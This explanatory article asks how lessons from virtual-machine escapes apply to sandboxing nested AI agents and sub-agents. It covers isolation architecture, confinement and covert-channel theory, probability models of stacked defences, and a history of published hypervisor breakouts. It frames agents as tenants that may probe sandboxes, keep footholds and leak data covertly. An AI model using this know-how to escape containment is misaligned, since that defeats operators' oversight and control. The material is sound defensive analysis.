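# What virtual machine escapes teach about containing nested AI processes

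## What a virtual machine isolates, and how AI agents come to be nested

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that runs on a real one and has its own operating system. IBM had such a system in production use by January 1967. Part of the appeal on shared mainframes was that when one operating system crashed, the others kept running. Cloud companies rely on VMs today because customers who have no grounds to trust each other run programs on the same hardware. The real machine and its system software are called the host, and each virtual machine on it is a guest. The hypervisor is the software that creates guests and keeps them apart. An escape occurs when code in a guest gains access to the host or to another guest.

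AI agents are now among the programs that need this kind of isolation. An agent is a language model joined to a program, called the harness, that carries out the actions the model picks, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page. The model usually runs on a different machine, so operators mostly need to contain the code it writes and the commands it issues. Careful operators run these in a sandbox, which is any environment meant to limit what the code inside it can reach. Agents also start sub-agents, and some create further sandboxes inside the one they already run in. How much safety each extra layer adds depends on what the layers consist of and which software they share.

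### One file, from the guest to the disk

When a program in a guest on a Linux host saves a file, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, because programs do not access disks directly. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, devices and processes. The guest has its own kernel, which handles the request much as it would on a real computer. It finds room for the file on its disk and passes the data to a disk driver.

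The disk is simulated, and its driver typically follows virtio, a standard for simulated devices. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026), a design for confining agents, describes how the driver makes a request. The driver puts the data into a buffer in memory that the host can also reach. It adds a short description of the buffer to a queue, giving the address, the length and whether the device should read or write. Then it signals that work is waiting.

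The processor executes most guest instructions directly, but certain events, such as an access to a simulated device, make it suspend the guest and switch back to the host, which is called a VM exit. *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2016) describes what happens next on a host with KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and QEMU, an ordinary program that simulates their devices. KVM looks up the reason for the exit and either handles it or returns control to QEMU. QEMU serves the request, reading and writing the guest's memory directly, as a real disk controller would. It then calls KVM again, which resumes the guest.

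QEMU turns the request into an ordinary file operation on the host. The host's kernel then passes that operation through its own file-system and block-storage code to the physical disk. *Cross-IP Request Coalescing* (Kim, Joo and Kim, 2026) describes this path and measures how long it takes. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that the guest's entire disk is often a single file on the host. In one common format, that file grows as the guest writes, so QEMU also keeps a map from positions on the guest's disk to positions in the file.

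So saving one file makes KVM, QEMU, and the host's file-system code, block-storage code and disk driver process input from the guest. The guest caused several host system calls without making any itself. gVisor's *Security Model*, the design document of an open-source sandbox, likewise explains that a VM rules out direct interaction with the host but still allows indirect interaction. A contained program's attack surface is all the code and services it can send input to. The code that handles the disk is only part of that surface, and a simulated network card or display adds more.

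The guest's kernel does not count as a defence, because an agent with administrator rights in its VM can replace the driver and put anything in the queue. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore assume an adversary who controls that kernel, and QEMU's *Security*, which sets out what the project's users may depend on, lists the whole guest as untrusted.

Designers also have a constant incentive to shorten the path, because every trip along it takes time. Kim and colleagues measured a round trip of 1.5 microseconds for a guest using one simulated disk, and 24.4 microseconds for eight disks under heavy load. Moving device handling into the host's kernel can save time, but gVisor's developers warn that such code can be more complex than a simple system call, and that flaws in it carry the same risks.

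### Containers and microVMs

A container leaves out most of this machinery. It is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, so when a program in a container saves a file, the system call goes straight to that kernel. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) names the main kernel features that isolate the group: namespaces, which give it its own process numbers, network and file mounts, and control groups, which limit its use of resources such as memory.

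Containers start quickly and have little overhead, but the gVisor project describes code confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which presents a framework for running agents on clusters of machines, likewise states that one kernel flaw is enough for an escape. The term "escape" applies to containers as well as VMs.

gVisor itself sits between the two. It puts a substitute kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. The substitute answers the container's system calls itself, and makes only a small permitted set of its own to the host.

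A microVM is a full VM with very few simulated devices. The best-known program for running microVMs is Firecracker, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, which does the job QEMU did in the saved-file example. At launch, according to AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*, a guest got a network card, a disk and a keyboard with a single button for resetting the machine. AWS wrote Firecracker in Rust, a language that prevents many kinds of memory error, and reported start-up in under 125 milliseconds. Firecracker simplifies almost nothing beyond device simulation. It still relies on KVM and the host's kernel, so a microVM and an ordinary VM on the same host are not entirely separate kinds of barrier.

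Most engineers who write about agents think a VM of either kind is safer than a container. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, a microVM sandbox for coding agents, treats this as settled for containers but declines to rank microVMs against some other mechanisms that share the host's kernel. gVisor's developers, who have a stake in the question because they offer an alternative to VMs, reply that the hardware feature alone doesn't settle it and that security depends largely on what the host exposes. The path of the saved file supports their point about exposure. A VM replaces a wide interface to the host's kernel with a narrower one, and how much security this adds depends on the quality of the code behind the narrower interface.

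### Three promises

"Isolated" sounds like one property, but it bundles three promises, and each can fail while the others hold.

When people talk about escapes, they usually have in mind the promise that the guest cannot change the host. The QEMU project considers a guest to have escaped as soon as its code runs inside the QEMU process. What the attacker can then do depends on how the operator set up the host. Ideally, a QEMU process holds only resources that its guest already has, so breaking into it gains nothing. The project acknowledges that this isn't fully true in practice, because QEMU needs host system calls that the guest lacks. The remedy is to run QEMU without administrator rights and confine it with the same kernel features that make containers, but most of those features only take effect if the management software turns them on.

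The guest cannot read other guests. In software this is largely a matter of giving each QEMU process its own guest's disk file and no one else's. Guests on one machine also share processors and caches, though, and information can leak through shared hardware, for example through timing. Such a leak is a side channel, and any code that runs on the machine can try to use one, sandboxed or not. No code crosses the boundary and the host stays intact, yet a password may still end up in the wrong guest. (None of this protects a guest from its host, which can ordinarily read all of a guest's memory. A confidential VM closes that direction: the processor encrypts the guest's memory so that the host cannot read it.)

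The guest can communicate only through permitted paths. Prasakis separates a "south" boundary, between the sandbox and the host, from a "north" boundary, between the sandbox and every other machine. The hypervisor enforces the south boundary. Security at the north boundary depends almost entirely on which connections the operator allowed and what is listening at the other end. An agent with a network connection and a working password can send out every file in its VM without attacking the hypervisor. Two guests that the operator meant to isolate from each other can also pass messages by misusing something they share, such as a cache or a busy disk. This is called a covert channel, and it differs from a side channel in that both ends cooperate.

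### Where a sub-agent runs

To use a sub-agent, the harness opens another conversation with a model, hands over part of the task and collects the result. This does not by itself add an isolation boundary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each sub-agent has its own context window (the text the model works from), tools and permissions. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a similar design, with several sub-agents working in parallel. Containment depends on where the sub-agent's commands run, and there are three possibilities. The lists below assume VMs and run from the outermost layer to the innermost.

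In a shared sandbox, the sub-agent runs inside its parent's sandbox:

- the host's kernel and hypervisor
- one guest kernel
- the parent's commands and the sub-agent's commands, side by side

The *Airlock* design works this way, with the agent, its tools and its sub-agents together in one VM. Any separation between a parent agent and its sub-agent depends on the harness and the guest's kernel. If either agent takes over that kernel, it also controls the other.

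In a sibling sandbox, a service outside the parent's sandbox creates a new one on request:

- the host's kernel and hypervisor, and the service that creates sandboxes
- two guest kernels, one for the parent and one for the sub-agent
- the parent's commands in one guest, the sub-agent's in the other

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, has a project that could play this role. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a controller that creates sandboxes from templates and keeps a pool of them ready so that new sessions don't have to wait. This isolates the parent and child from each other, but the child is no more isolated from the host than the parent is. If the parent can send requests to the sandbox service, the service also becomes something the parent could attack.

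In an inner sandbox, the parent runs the sub-agent's sandbox inside its own:

- the host's kernel and hypervisor
- the parent's guest, with its kernel, its commands and the sandbox software it runs
- the inner sandbox, with a kernel of its own if it is a VM
- the sub-agent's commands

Only the inner sandbox adds depth, meaning that it puts more boundaries between the sub-agent and the host than there are between the parent and the host. The inner sandbox can be a container or a VM. Docker, a container software company, sells microVMs in which a coding agent can build and run containers. When the inner sandbox is a VM, the arrangement is called nested virtualization, because a hypervisor runs inside a virtual machine and has its own guests. Engineers call the host's hypervisor L0, the guest that runs the second hypervisor L1, and the guest of that guest L2.

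AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* describes nested virtualization on ordinary rented VMs. According to AWS re:Post, the feature has been available on them since February 2026. The document lists everyday uses, such as running phone emulators and Docker's desktop software. An AI agent that does a developer's job has the same reasons as a developer to run one VM inside another.

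The protection added by nesting has limits. The parent controls the inner sandbox and can open it, so the sandbox protects the parent from the child but does not contain the parent. The inner sandbox's isolation can also weaken without anyone noticing. If the outer VM does not offer nested virtualization, QEMU can still run a guest by translating its instructions in software, but the QEMU project says that users must not rely on this mode for isolation. A second layer also adds little if a single fault can defeat both, which is called a common-cause failure. When a host and its guest both run KVM, a bug in KVM could be such a fault. gVisor's developers argue that their own two layers are different because the substitute kernel and the host's kernel share no code, so an attacker needs a flaw in each.

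### A tenant that keeps trying

Cloud companies have long assumed that any tenant could be malicious, and one of Firecracker's founding rules was to treat every customer's workload that way. A skilled person can rent a VM and study it for weeks, but most hostile code is a fixed program that tries only the attacks its author wrote into it. On a host with the right fixes, it fails the same way every time.

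An agent can read the error message, form another idea and write new code to test it. OpenAI offers its service for models that work for hours, on infrastructure that keeps them running for days. Long running times are useful for big programming jobs, but they would also give an agent more time to probe a sandbox. Patching promptly helps less against such an agent, because it may find a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix when someone finds or uses it. Abdollahi and colleagues even call agents "experts at exploiting security defects", citing OpenAI's report on escapes during training.

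Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary even if it has no hostile intent, because the host has to withstand the same commands whether a web page gave the agent malicious instructions or the model made a mistake.

This tenant seems most unusual in how much the operator lets it do. Its ordinary work includes installing packages, running code that nobody has reviewed and investigating failures, so an attack may be hard to distinguish from difficult debugging. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) says that agents "probe the environment in unpredictable ways", and gives this as a reason for putting each session in its own VM. Cognition sells agents that run this way, but its description fits what people ask coding agents to do.

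Agents also run for longer than the workloads that some isolation systems were designed for. AWS designed Firecracker primarily for short-lived jobs. Cognition saves a session's memory, processes and files while the agent waits for a colleague's review, and restores them hours or days later. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, which stops one user's data from contaminating another's. But during a session that lasts for days, the agent keeps everything it has learned about the sandbox's defenses.

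## What theory says about stacking layers of isolation

Computer scientists worked out much of the theory of containing programs in the early 1970s, when virtual machines ran on mainframes. They studied how information gets out of a confined program and which computers can run virtual machines inside virtual machines. Their theory doesn't give the odds of an escape, but engineers who study why backup systems fail together have useful tools for estimating them.

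### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program written by someone else. Systems of the time could already stop the service from reading the customer's other files, but Lampson worried that it would pass on the data the customer had given it. Unlike a wrong answer, which gives the customer evidence for a complaint, a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run any such program so that it can send information only to its caller.

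Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the kind of channel they use:

- A storage channel is anything the service can write and an outsider can read, now or later. Files are the obvious case, but the lock that stops two programs from opening one file at the same time also works, one bit at a time.
- A legitimate channel carries information that the outsider is supposed to get. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
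- A covert channel was never meant to carry information at all, such as the service's effect on how busy the machine is. Noise slows it down, but a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

Engineers now use "covert channel" for many storage channels too. An AI agent's main legitimate channel is the work it produces. A code change or a report often reaches well beyond the person who asked for it, and it can hold far more hidden data than a bill.

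Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to confine it. Lampson thought this hopelessly impractical, since even an ordinary request to the operating system counts as a call. His weaker rule was that if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. This rule applies directly to sub-agents, because cutting an agent off from the network achieves little if it can start a sub-agent that has a connection.

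The operating system cannot be confined in this way, so the customer has to trust it to block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For covert channels, he proposed that the caller specify how the program may load the machine, and that the operating system enforce this by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. A less wasteful option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels carries "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", while closing the other kinds adds little overhead. Researchers still measure such leaks between virtual machines.

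Stacking hypervisors does little about this, because the innermost guest still shares a processor and disk with everything else on the machine. Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between calls. An agent whose session stays alive for days breaks that rule by design.

### Which machines can nest

In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out what a processor needs to support a hypervisor. They set three requirements. Programs in a guest must behave as they would on the real machine, apart from timing and available memory. Most instructions must run directly on the processor. The hypervisor must keep complete control of resources, so that no guest can reach memory it was not given.

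Popek and Goldberg's model is a simple processor with a supervisor mode for the hypervisor and a user mode for everything else. An instruction traps when the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor. A privileged instruction runs in supervisor mode and traps in user mode. An instruction is sensitive if it changes the mode or the program's share of memory, or if its result depends on the mode or the program's location in real memory. Popek and Goldberg proved that a hypervisor can be built if every sensitive instruction is privileged. The University of Notre Dame's *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* describes this as perhaps the most important result in computer science that people have persistently ignored.

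The proof constructs the hypervisor. Harmless instructions run directly. Each sensitive instruction traps, and the hypervisor simulates its effect on the guest alone. Since each instruction then has the right effect, any finite sequence of them does too.

The VAX, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation, did not meet the condition because some of its sensitive instructions did not trap. In *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe having to change the processor's microcode, its lowest level of programming, before they could build a high-security hypervisor for it.

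Under the theorem about nesting, a machine is recursively virtualizable if it is virtualizable and someone can write a hypervisor for it that does not depend on timing. Such a hypervisor is a program, so it runs in a guest just as it would on the real machine, and another hypervisor can run inside that one in the same way. In the model, only memory limits the depth of nesting.

These theorems are about what someone could build, and they assume that the hypervisor's code is correct. A mistake in simulating one trapped instruction can give a guest control of the whole machine. A few teams have since proved properties of particular hypervisors, which is a different and much harder task. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing, so it doesn't cover Lampson's covert channels. The model has no input or output devices, so the guarantee leaves out nearly all of a saved file's path, from the guest's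 disk driver to the physical disk.

Real hardware can also run out of privilege levels before it runs out of memory. The VAX had four, and each layer of nesting left fewer of them for the software above it. Karger and colleagues worked out that a fourth-level hypervisor would have had no protection from its own guests.

### Two layers, multiplied

Donovan and Madnick (1975) made an early case for adding layers in *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity*. In an ordinary computer, one logical error in the operating system can defeat all the protection. If that operating system runs as a guest on a hypervisor, an attacker who takes it over must still defeat the hypervisor, and the structure extends to more levels. Security engineers call this defence in depth. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's defined it as managing risk with "diverse defensive strategies", so that if one layer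 is inadequate, another holds.

Stacking layers is appealing because it can make escape much less likely. The probabilities in the examples that follow are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an agent has a 0.05 chance (1 in 20) of breaching a given layer during one long task. If it has to get through two such layers, and breaches of the two are independent, its chance is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

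*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) defends the use of probabilities in security against engineers who reject them because attacks are deliberate. It argues that uncertainty remains even when an attack is intentional, since the attacker does not know which flaws the system has, and the owner does not know what the attacker will try or when it will work. A probability here expresses strength of belief. Littlewood and Strigini do not expect accurate forecasts from it, but they argue that using it forces people who compare two designs to state their assumptions.

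The most important assumption in this example is that the layers fail independently. The chance that both fail is the chance that the inner one fails multiplied by the chance that the outer one fails *given that the inner one already has*. An agent that has just taken over the middle layer may have more ways to attack the host than it had before, in which case the second probability is higher than 0.05.

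### Shared causes

Multiplication also fails when the layers are exposed to a common-cause failure, a problem the nuclear industry has studied since the 1970s. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause, such as a design error, and a coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes all the components to it. Their examples of coupling factors include shared software, hardware, procedures and maintenance staff. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has its analysts group similar components that are likely to fail together.

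The most common way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause takes out every component at once. If a tenth of the breaches in the example are of this kind, then:

- the chance of a breach from a shared cause is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005;
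- each layer's remaining chance of a breach is 0.045, so the chance of two separate breaches is 0.045 × 0.045, or about 0.002;
- the total is about 0.007.

That is nearly three times the figure for independent layers, and most of it comes from the shared cause. A third layer hardly helps, because the 0.005 stays where it is:

| Share of breaches with a common cause | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
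| None | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| One tenth | 0.0070 | 0.0051 |
| One half | 0.0256 | 0.0250 |
| All | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a twentieth lowers the two-layer figure to 0.0048, which is slightly better than the result of adding a third layer of the same kind.

A tenth may be too optimistic for nested hypervisors. Rausand and Lundteigen report that one industrial safety standard gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and the equipment they control. Those physical devices can wear out separately, but two copies of the same hypervisor have the same flaws from the day they are installed, unless their versions or settings differ.

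The main objection to defence in depth as people often practise it is that an attacker who can defeat one system will have no trouble with a second copy. Littlewood and Strigini accept this argument for some attacks and reject it for others. Extra servers add work for an attacker who must guess a separate password for each one, but they add almost none if all the servers contain the same back door. Whether a second sandbox is worth having therefore depends on what kind of failure the operator expects.

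### Different code is not enough

Building the layers from different code, as gVisor's developers did with their two kernels, keeps a single bug in shared code from compromising both layers. But it doesn't justify multiplying the probabilities of escaping each layer to get the probability of escaping both, because people who write programs separately still tend to make mistakes in the same places.

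In the classic 1986 test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. They then ran every version on a million random inputs. Twenty-three versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, yet on some inputs eight versions failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected if the versions failed independently.

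AI programmers show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and counted 429 joint failures, against an expected 115. Many were traced to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and programs failed together even when they were written in different languages or by different brands of agent. This should worry anyone who nests hypervisors from different suppliers, since both suppliers have to implement the same processor manual and often the same standards for simulated devices.

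Diversity still reduced failures in the same experiment. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three deciding by majority vote failed 131 times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how far such voting falls short of what independent failures would allow, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs gave a little over 40% of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. This suggests that two sandbox layers written by the same model would be more likely to share flaws than layers written by different models.

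None of these experiments involved an attacker. Their inputs were random or came from fixed tests, whereas an agent trying to escape will look for inputs that fail. The numbers therefore can't be applied to sandboxes, though the reason for the overlap probably can. An operator also can't expect to establish by testing that layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

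Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that covers layers with no code in common. They wrote it for pairs of intrusion detectors, but it fits walls equally well:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average chances that each layer fails. The last term, the covariance, measures how much the attacks that are hard for one layer to stop are also hard for the other. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and get through either layer with probability 0.01, while the other half are skilled and get through with probability 0.09. Each layer still fails 5% of the time on average. But the chance that both fail is the average of 0.01² and 0.09², which is 0.0041, not the 0.0025 we would get if the layers failed independently. The layers share no flaw in this example, but both are weaker against skilled attacks.

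If one layer is instead strong where the other is weak, every attack has a 0.01 chance against one and a 0.09 chance against the other. The chance of getting past both falls to 0.0009, which is lower than if the layers failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer for its strength against whatever is most likely to get past the others. For an agent's sandbox, this favours following a hypervisor with a different kind of layer, such as strict limits on network connections, over adding a second hypervisor.

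### What the inner wall costs the outer one

The calculations so far treat the outer layer as equally strong whatever runs inside it. Nested virtualization changes the outer layer, because the host's hypervisor needs extra code to let a guest act as a hypervisor and to process the resulting requests. Researchers have found flaws in this kind of code.

*Securing Virtual Machine Monitors* (Karger, 2009) makes the related argument that a single system can never be as secure in a VM as on its own hardware, because the hypervisor's code has to be correct as well as the operating system's. In a survey Karger cites, 55% of business technology professionals thought a system in a VM was as safe as one on a physical server, and another 20% thought it safer. The security benefit of VMs comes from keeping several guests apart. A layer can therefore protect one party while exposing another, and with nested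 agents the two parties are the sub-agent and its parent.

Suppose the outer wall fails with probability 0.02 when nesting is disabled and 0.05 when it is enabled. With nesting disabled, a sub-agent shares its parent's sandbox and only has to get through the outer wall, so its chance of reaching the host is 0.02. With nesting enabled, the sub-agent can run in an inner VM. If that VM also fails with probability 0.05, the sub-agent's chance of reaching the host falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, one eighth of what it was. But the parent runs outside the inner VM, so its chance rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

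The break-even point for the sub-agent is easy to derive. Let *a* be the outer wall's failure probability without nesting, *d* the amount that nesting adds, and *i* the failure probability of the inner wall. The inner VM improves the sub-agent's containment when

i × (a + d) < a, or i < a / (a + d).

With these numbers the limit is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, so even a weak inner VM is worth having if the failures are independent. Shared causes shrink this margin quickly. In the beta-factor model, once about 38% of breaches have a common cause, the sub-agent's chance of reaching the host rises back above 0.02, and the inner VM makes containment worse for both agents.

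Nesting lowers the total risk to the host only if the sub-agent is at least 1.7 times as likely to attack as its parent. This again assumes independent walls, and it ignores the rare case in which both agents attack. A sub-agent whose job is to read untrusted web pages could be that much more likely to attack, but it is hard to see why it would be when both agents are the same model doing similar work.

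Inner containers and sibling sandboxes both avoid this trade-off. An inner container doesn't need the host to permit nesting, so the parent's chance of escape stays at 0.02. Even if the container failed one time in five, the sub-agent's chance would be 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. Sibling sandboxes leave both agents at 0.02, plus whatever risk comes from the service that creates them. Karger and colleagues faced the same choice on the VAX and left nesting out because they judged that it would add significant complexity to the code that everything else depended on and had little value for ordinary users.

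### Many attempts

A small chance of escape grows if an agent can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hundred tries at 1% each, the chance is about 63%.

Resetting the sandbox between tries makes a large difference when there are two layers. Suppose the layers are independent and each fails on 5% of tries. If the operator resets the sandbox after every try, the agent must breach both layers in a single try, and its chance of escaping within a hundred tries is 22%. If the agent instead keeps its position after breaching the inner layer and spends its remaining tries on the outer one, its chance is 96%. Against an agent that keeps its position, the second layer mostly delays escape, which is useful only if someone notices the first breach and acts on it.

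Escape attempts are rarely independent. Agents learn from their failures, which makes escape more likely than it would be if attempts were independent, while repeating an attack that cannot work makes it less likely. Sandboxes that share a design can also fail together. Suppose a hundred agents are in a hundred identical sandboxes, and there is a 1% chance that the design contains a flaw they can find. If they all search equally well, either all of them escape or none do, so the chance of at least one escape is 1%. If each sandbox instead had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one escape would be 63%. The average number of escapes is one in both cases.

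For an operator who could survive one escape but not a hundred, the uniform fleet is the worse choice. Real agents also may not each have to find the flaw themselves. Littlewood and Strigini point out that after someone discovers a hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. Uniformity also makes success weaker evidence of security. If a hundred identical sandboxes have all withstood the same attack, the operator knows little more than if one had.

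## The public record of hypervisor breakouts

The public record of virtual machine escapes goes back to at least 2007. It consists of vendors' advisories, researchers' papers and, more recently, accounts of attacks. It shows which parts of a hypervisor have failed and how long the flaws went unnoticed, but no public data give real values for the failure probabilities in the worked examples.

### Simulated devices

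Many of the best-known escapes exploit errors in the code that simulated devices use to process whatever the guest sends them. In an April advisory, the hypervisor maker VMware (2009) warned of a critical flaw in its simulated display that might let a guest run code on the host. Kostya Kortchinsky, a researcher at the security company Immunity, wrote Cloudburst, an attack that did this. Many people still doubted that such attacks existed. The Pwnie Awards, a yearly prize for security research, compared escapes in *The 2009 Pwnie Nominee For Best Privilege Escalation Bug* to unicorns, which people have heard of but never seen.

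After VMware released a patch, Immunity added the attack to Canvas, its commercial tool for testing defences, according to Dark Reading's *'Cloudburst' memory-corruption exploit released with Immunity's new version of Canvas*. Anyone with a Canvas licence could then break out of an unpatched VM without Kortchinsky's skill.

Nelson Elhage presented Virtunoid, an escape from KVM, at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2011. The flaw was in QEMU's simulation of a chipset. Because of a missing check, QEMU could keep using a device's memory after the device was gone. This is called a use-after-free, a common kind of memory error.

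The VENOM flaw, published in 2015, could let a guest run code on the host. Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found it in QEMU's simulated floppy disk controller. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability* (2015) dates the flaw to 2004 and lists Xen, KVM and VirtualBox among the affected hypervisors. They were vulnerable because they all used QEMU's device code or code derived from it. An operator who ran Xen inside KVM to avoid depending on one supplier could therefore have had the same flaw in both layers. VMware's products and Microsoft's Hyper-V were not vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *11-year-old VM escape bug opens host machines to compromise*.

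The VENOM flaw was in the code for a virtual floppy drive. Geffner told eWEEK, in *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk*, that many platforms were vulnerable even if nobody had added the drive. iTnews' *Venom vulnerability poisons Xen hypervisor* explains that a separate bug in Xen kept the controller's code active after an administrator had disabled the drive. *Breaking Turtles All the Way Down*, a paper by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues on VMware's server hypervisor, cites the floppy drive as an example of the strict preconditions that most public escapes had relied on, but the precondition was weaker than the paper suggests. An operator can't assume that switching a feature off removes its code from the attack surface.

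CrowdStrike was also worried about security appliances that open suspicious files in a VM to see what they do. These often run the files with administrator rights, so malware could have used VENOM to take over the machine meant to detect it. An AI agent's sandbox has much the same problem, since it also runs untrusted code on the machine meant to contain it.

MicroVMs have far fewer devices, but they have had such flaws too. In April 2026 AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) described an out-of-bounds write, another error in which a program writes outside the memory it should use, in the code that connects Firecracker's guests to their simulated devices. A guest's administrator could crash the Firecracker process and, under further conditions, might run code on the host. Firecracker's use of Rust did not prevent this error. The faulty code belonged to an optional feature that is off by default. Operators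 who could not update at once could turn the feature off, although this slowed disk and network traffic. Anthropic found the flaw with one of its Claude models and reported it.

### Conveniences

VMware Workstation, a hypervisor for desktop computers, let users share a folder between host and guest. The feature was on by default, but nothing was shared until the user chose a folder. In 2007 Greg MacManus of the security company iDefense found that a guest could use the feature to reach files outside that folder. iDefense's *VMware Workstation Shared Folders Directory Traversal Vulnerability* (2007) explains that the code that checked file names was faulty, so a guest could read or write any file that the person running Workstation could. If the shared folder was read-only, the guest could still read those files but not change them.

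While studying a flaw that VMware had already fixed, Gerardo Richarte of Core Security noticed that the fix had not removed the underlying mistake. Core Security's *Path Traversal Vulnerability in VMware's Shared Folders Implementation* (2008) describes a second way to bypass the same check with the same result, even on systems where the first fix was installed.

VMware's server products were safe from this flaw because, according to VMware, they had no shared folders. Operators of coding agents can't always do without shared folders. If an operator shares a project folder with an agent's VM so that a person can see the work, the safety of the host's files again depends on a program checking file names correctly.

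### The hypervisor's core

Insinuator, a security research blog, listed seven well-known breakouts or groups of breakouts from 2007 to 2012. Most exploited extra functions, such as shared folders, graphics and simulated hardware. By the blog's count, only two involved a hypervisor's basic work of sharing resources and isolating guests.

A more recent flaw, ITScape, was in KVM itself. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, disclosed it on 10 June 2026. *How to defend ARM64 cloud infrastructure from ITScape* (Simmons, 2026) places it in KVM's simulation of an interrupt controller, the component that tells a processor when a device needs attention. A race condition, an error that appears only when operations overlap in a certain order, caused a use-after-free in the host's kernel. The flaw existed only on computers with Arm processors. On those, according to VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*,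 a customer with administrator rights in one VM could take over the host and reach every other VM on it.

ITScape could also count as a device flaw, since an interrupt controller is a device, but its location made it more serious than VENOM. VENOM gave an attacker control of a QEMU process, which a careful operator could have confined in advance. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46316* points out that ITScape bypassed such protections because KVM runs inside the host's kernel. A microVM also relies on KVM, so its exposure to such flaws depends on which parts of KVM its guest can still use.

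### Chains of flaws against ESXi

ESXi, VMware's hypervisor for servers, has two layers between a guest and the host. Much of the device simulation for each VM runs in a process called VMX. Since version 6.5, ESXi has confined that process in a sandbox that limits which files, connections and system calls it may use. An attacker who takes over VMX must then also escape the sandbox to reach the host.

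A hypervisor's design affects how much an attacker can gain from an escape flaw. VMware fixed several such flaws in 2024, and MITRE's *TID-208* quotes it as explaining that the same flaw could give an attacker the whole machine on its desktop products, while on ESXi the sandbox would contain the attack. But VMware's advisory also included a flaw that let an attacker out of the sandbox.

Zhao and colleagues had already got through both layers in 2018, in what they describe as the first public escape from ESXi. They used two memory errors in the simulated network card to get out of the virtual machine, then a mistake in the sandbox's rules to get out of the sandbox. VMware recommended that network card as the default because it was the fastest, so it was probably present in most VMs.

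Broadcom, which now owns VMware, disclosed three flaws in its advisory *VMSA-2025-0004* on 4 March 2025. The advisory stated that attacks using all three had apparently already taken place. Microsoft's threat intelligence team had reported the flaws. One, in the channel through which guests and host exchange messages, gave an attacker control of the VMX process. Another let code in that process escape the sandbox by writing to the host's kernel. The third, in the file-sharing system that had also failed in 2007 and 2008, leaked memory from VMX.

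In December 2025 the security company Huntress stopped an intrusion in which the attackers had deployed a toolkit for escaping from ESXi. Huntress' *The Great VM Escape* concludes with moderate confidence that the toolkit used these three flaws. It covered 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to version 8.0. One of its files had a build date of 2 November 2023, so Huntress thinks the developers may have had a working zero-day more than a year before Broadcom's advisory. The date is suggestive but not conclusive, because the file only handles communication and contains no exploit code, although its folder name mentions VM escapes. Security Affairs' *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware attacks* reports that criminals were using at least one of the flaws in ransomware attacks by February 2026.

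Both chains needed three flaws, so the second layer made escape harder. But the layers may not have failed independently, since one company wrote both and a team able to find the first flaw was evidently able to find the others.

The table lists the single-level VM escapes described so far. "None reported" means only that the accounts cited here mention no attack.

| Year | Product | Component | Found by | Use in attacks |
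|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | VMware Workstation | Shared folders | Greg MacManus, iDefense | None reported |
| 2008 | VMware desktop products | Shared folders | Gerardo Richarte, Core Security | None reported |
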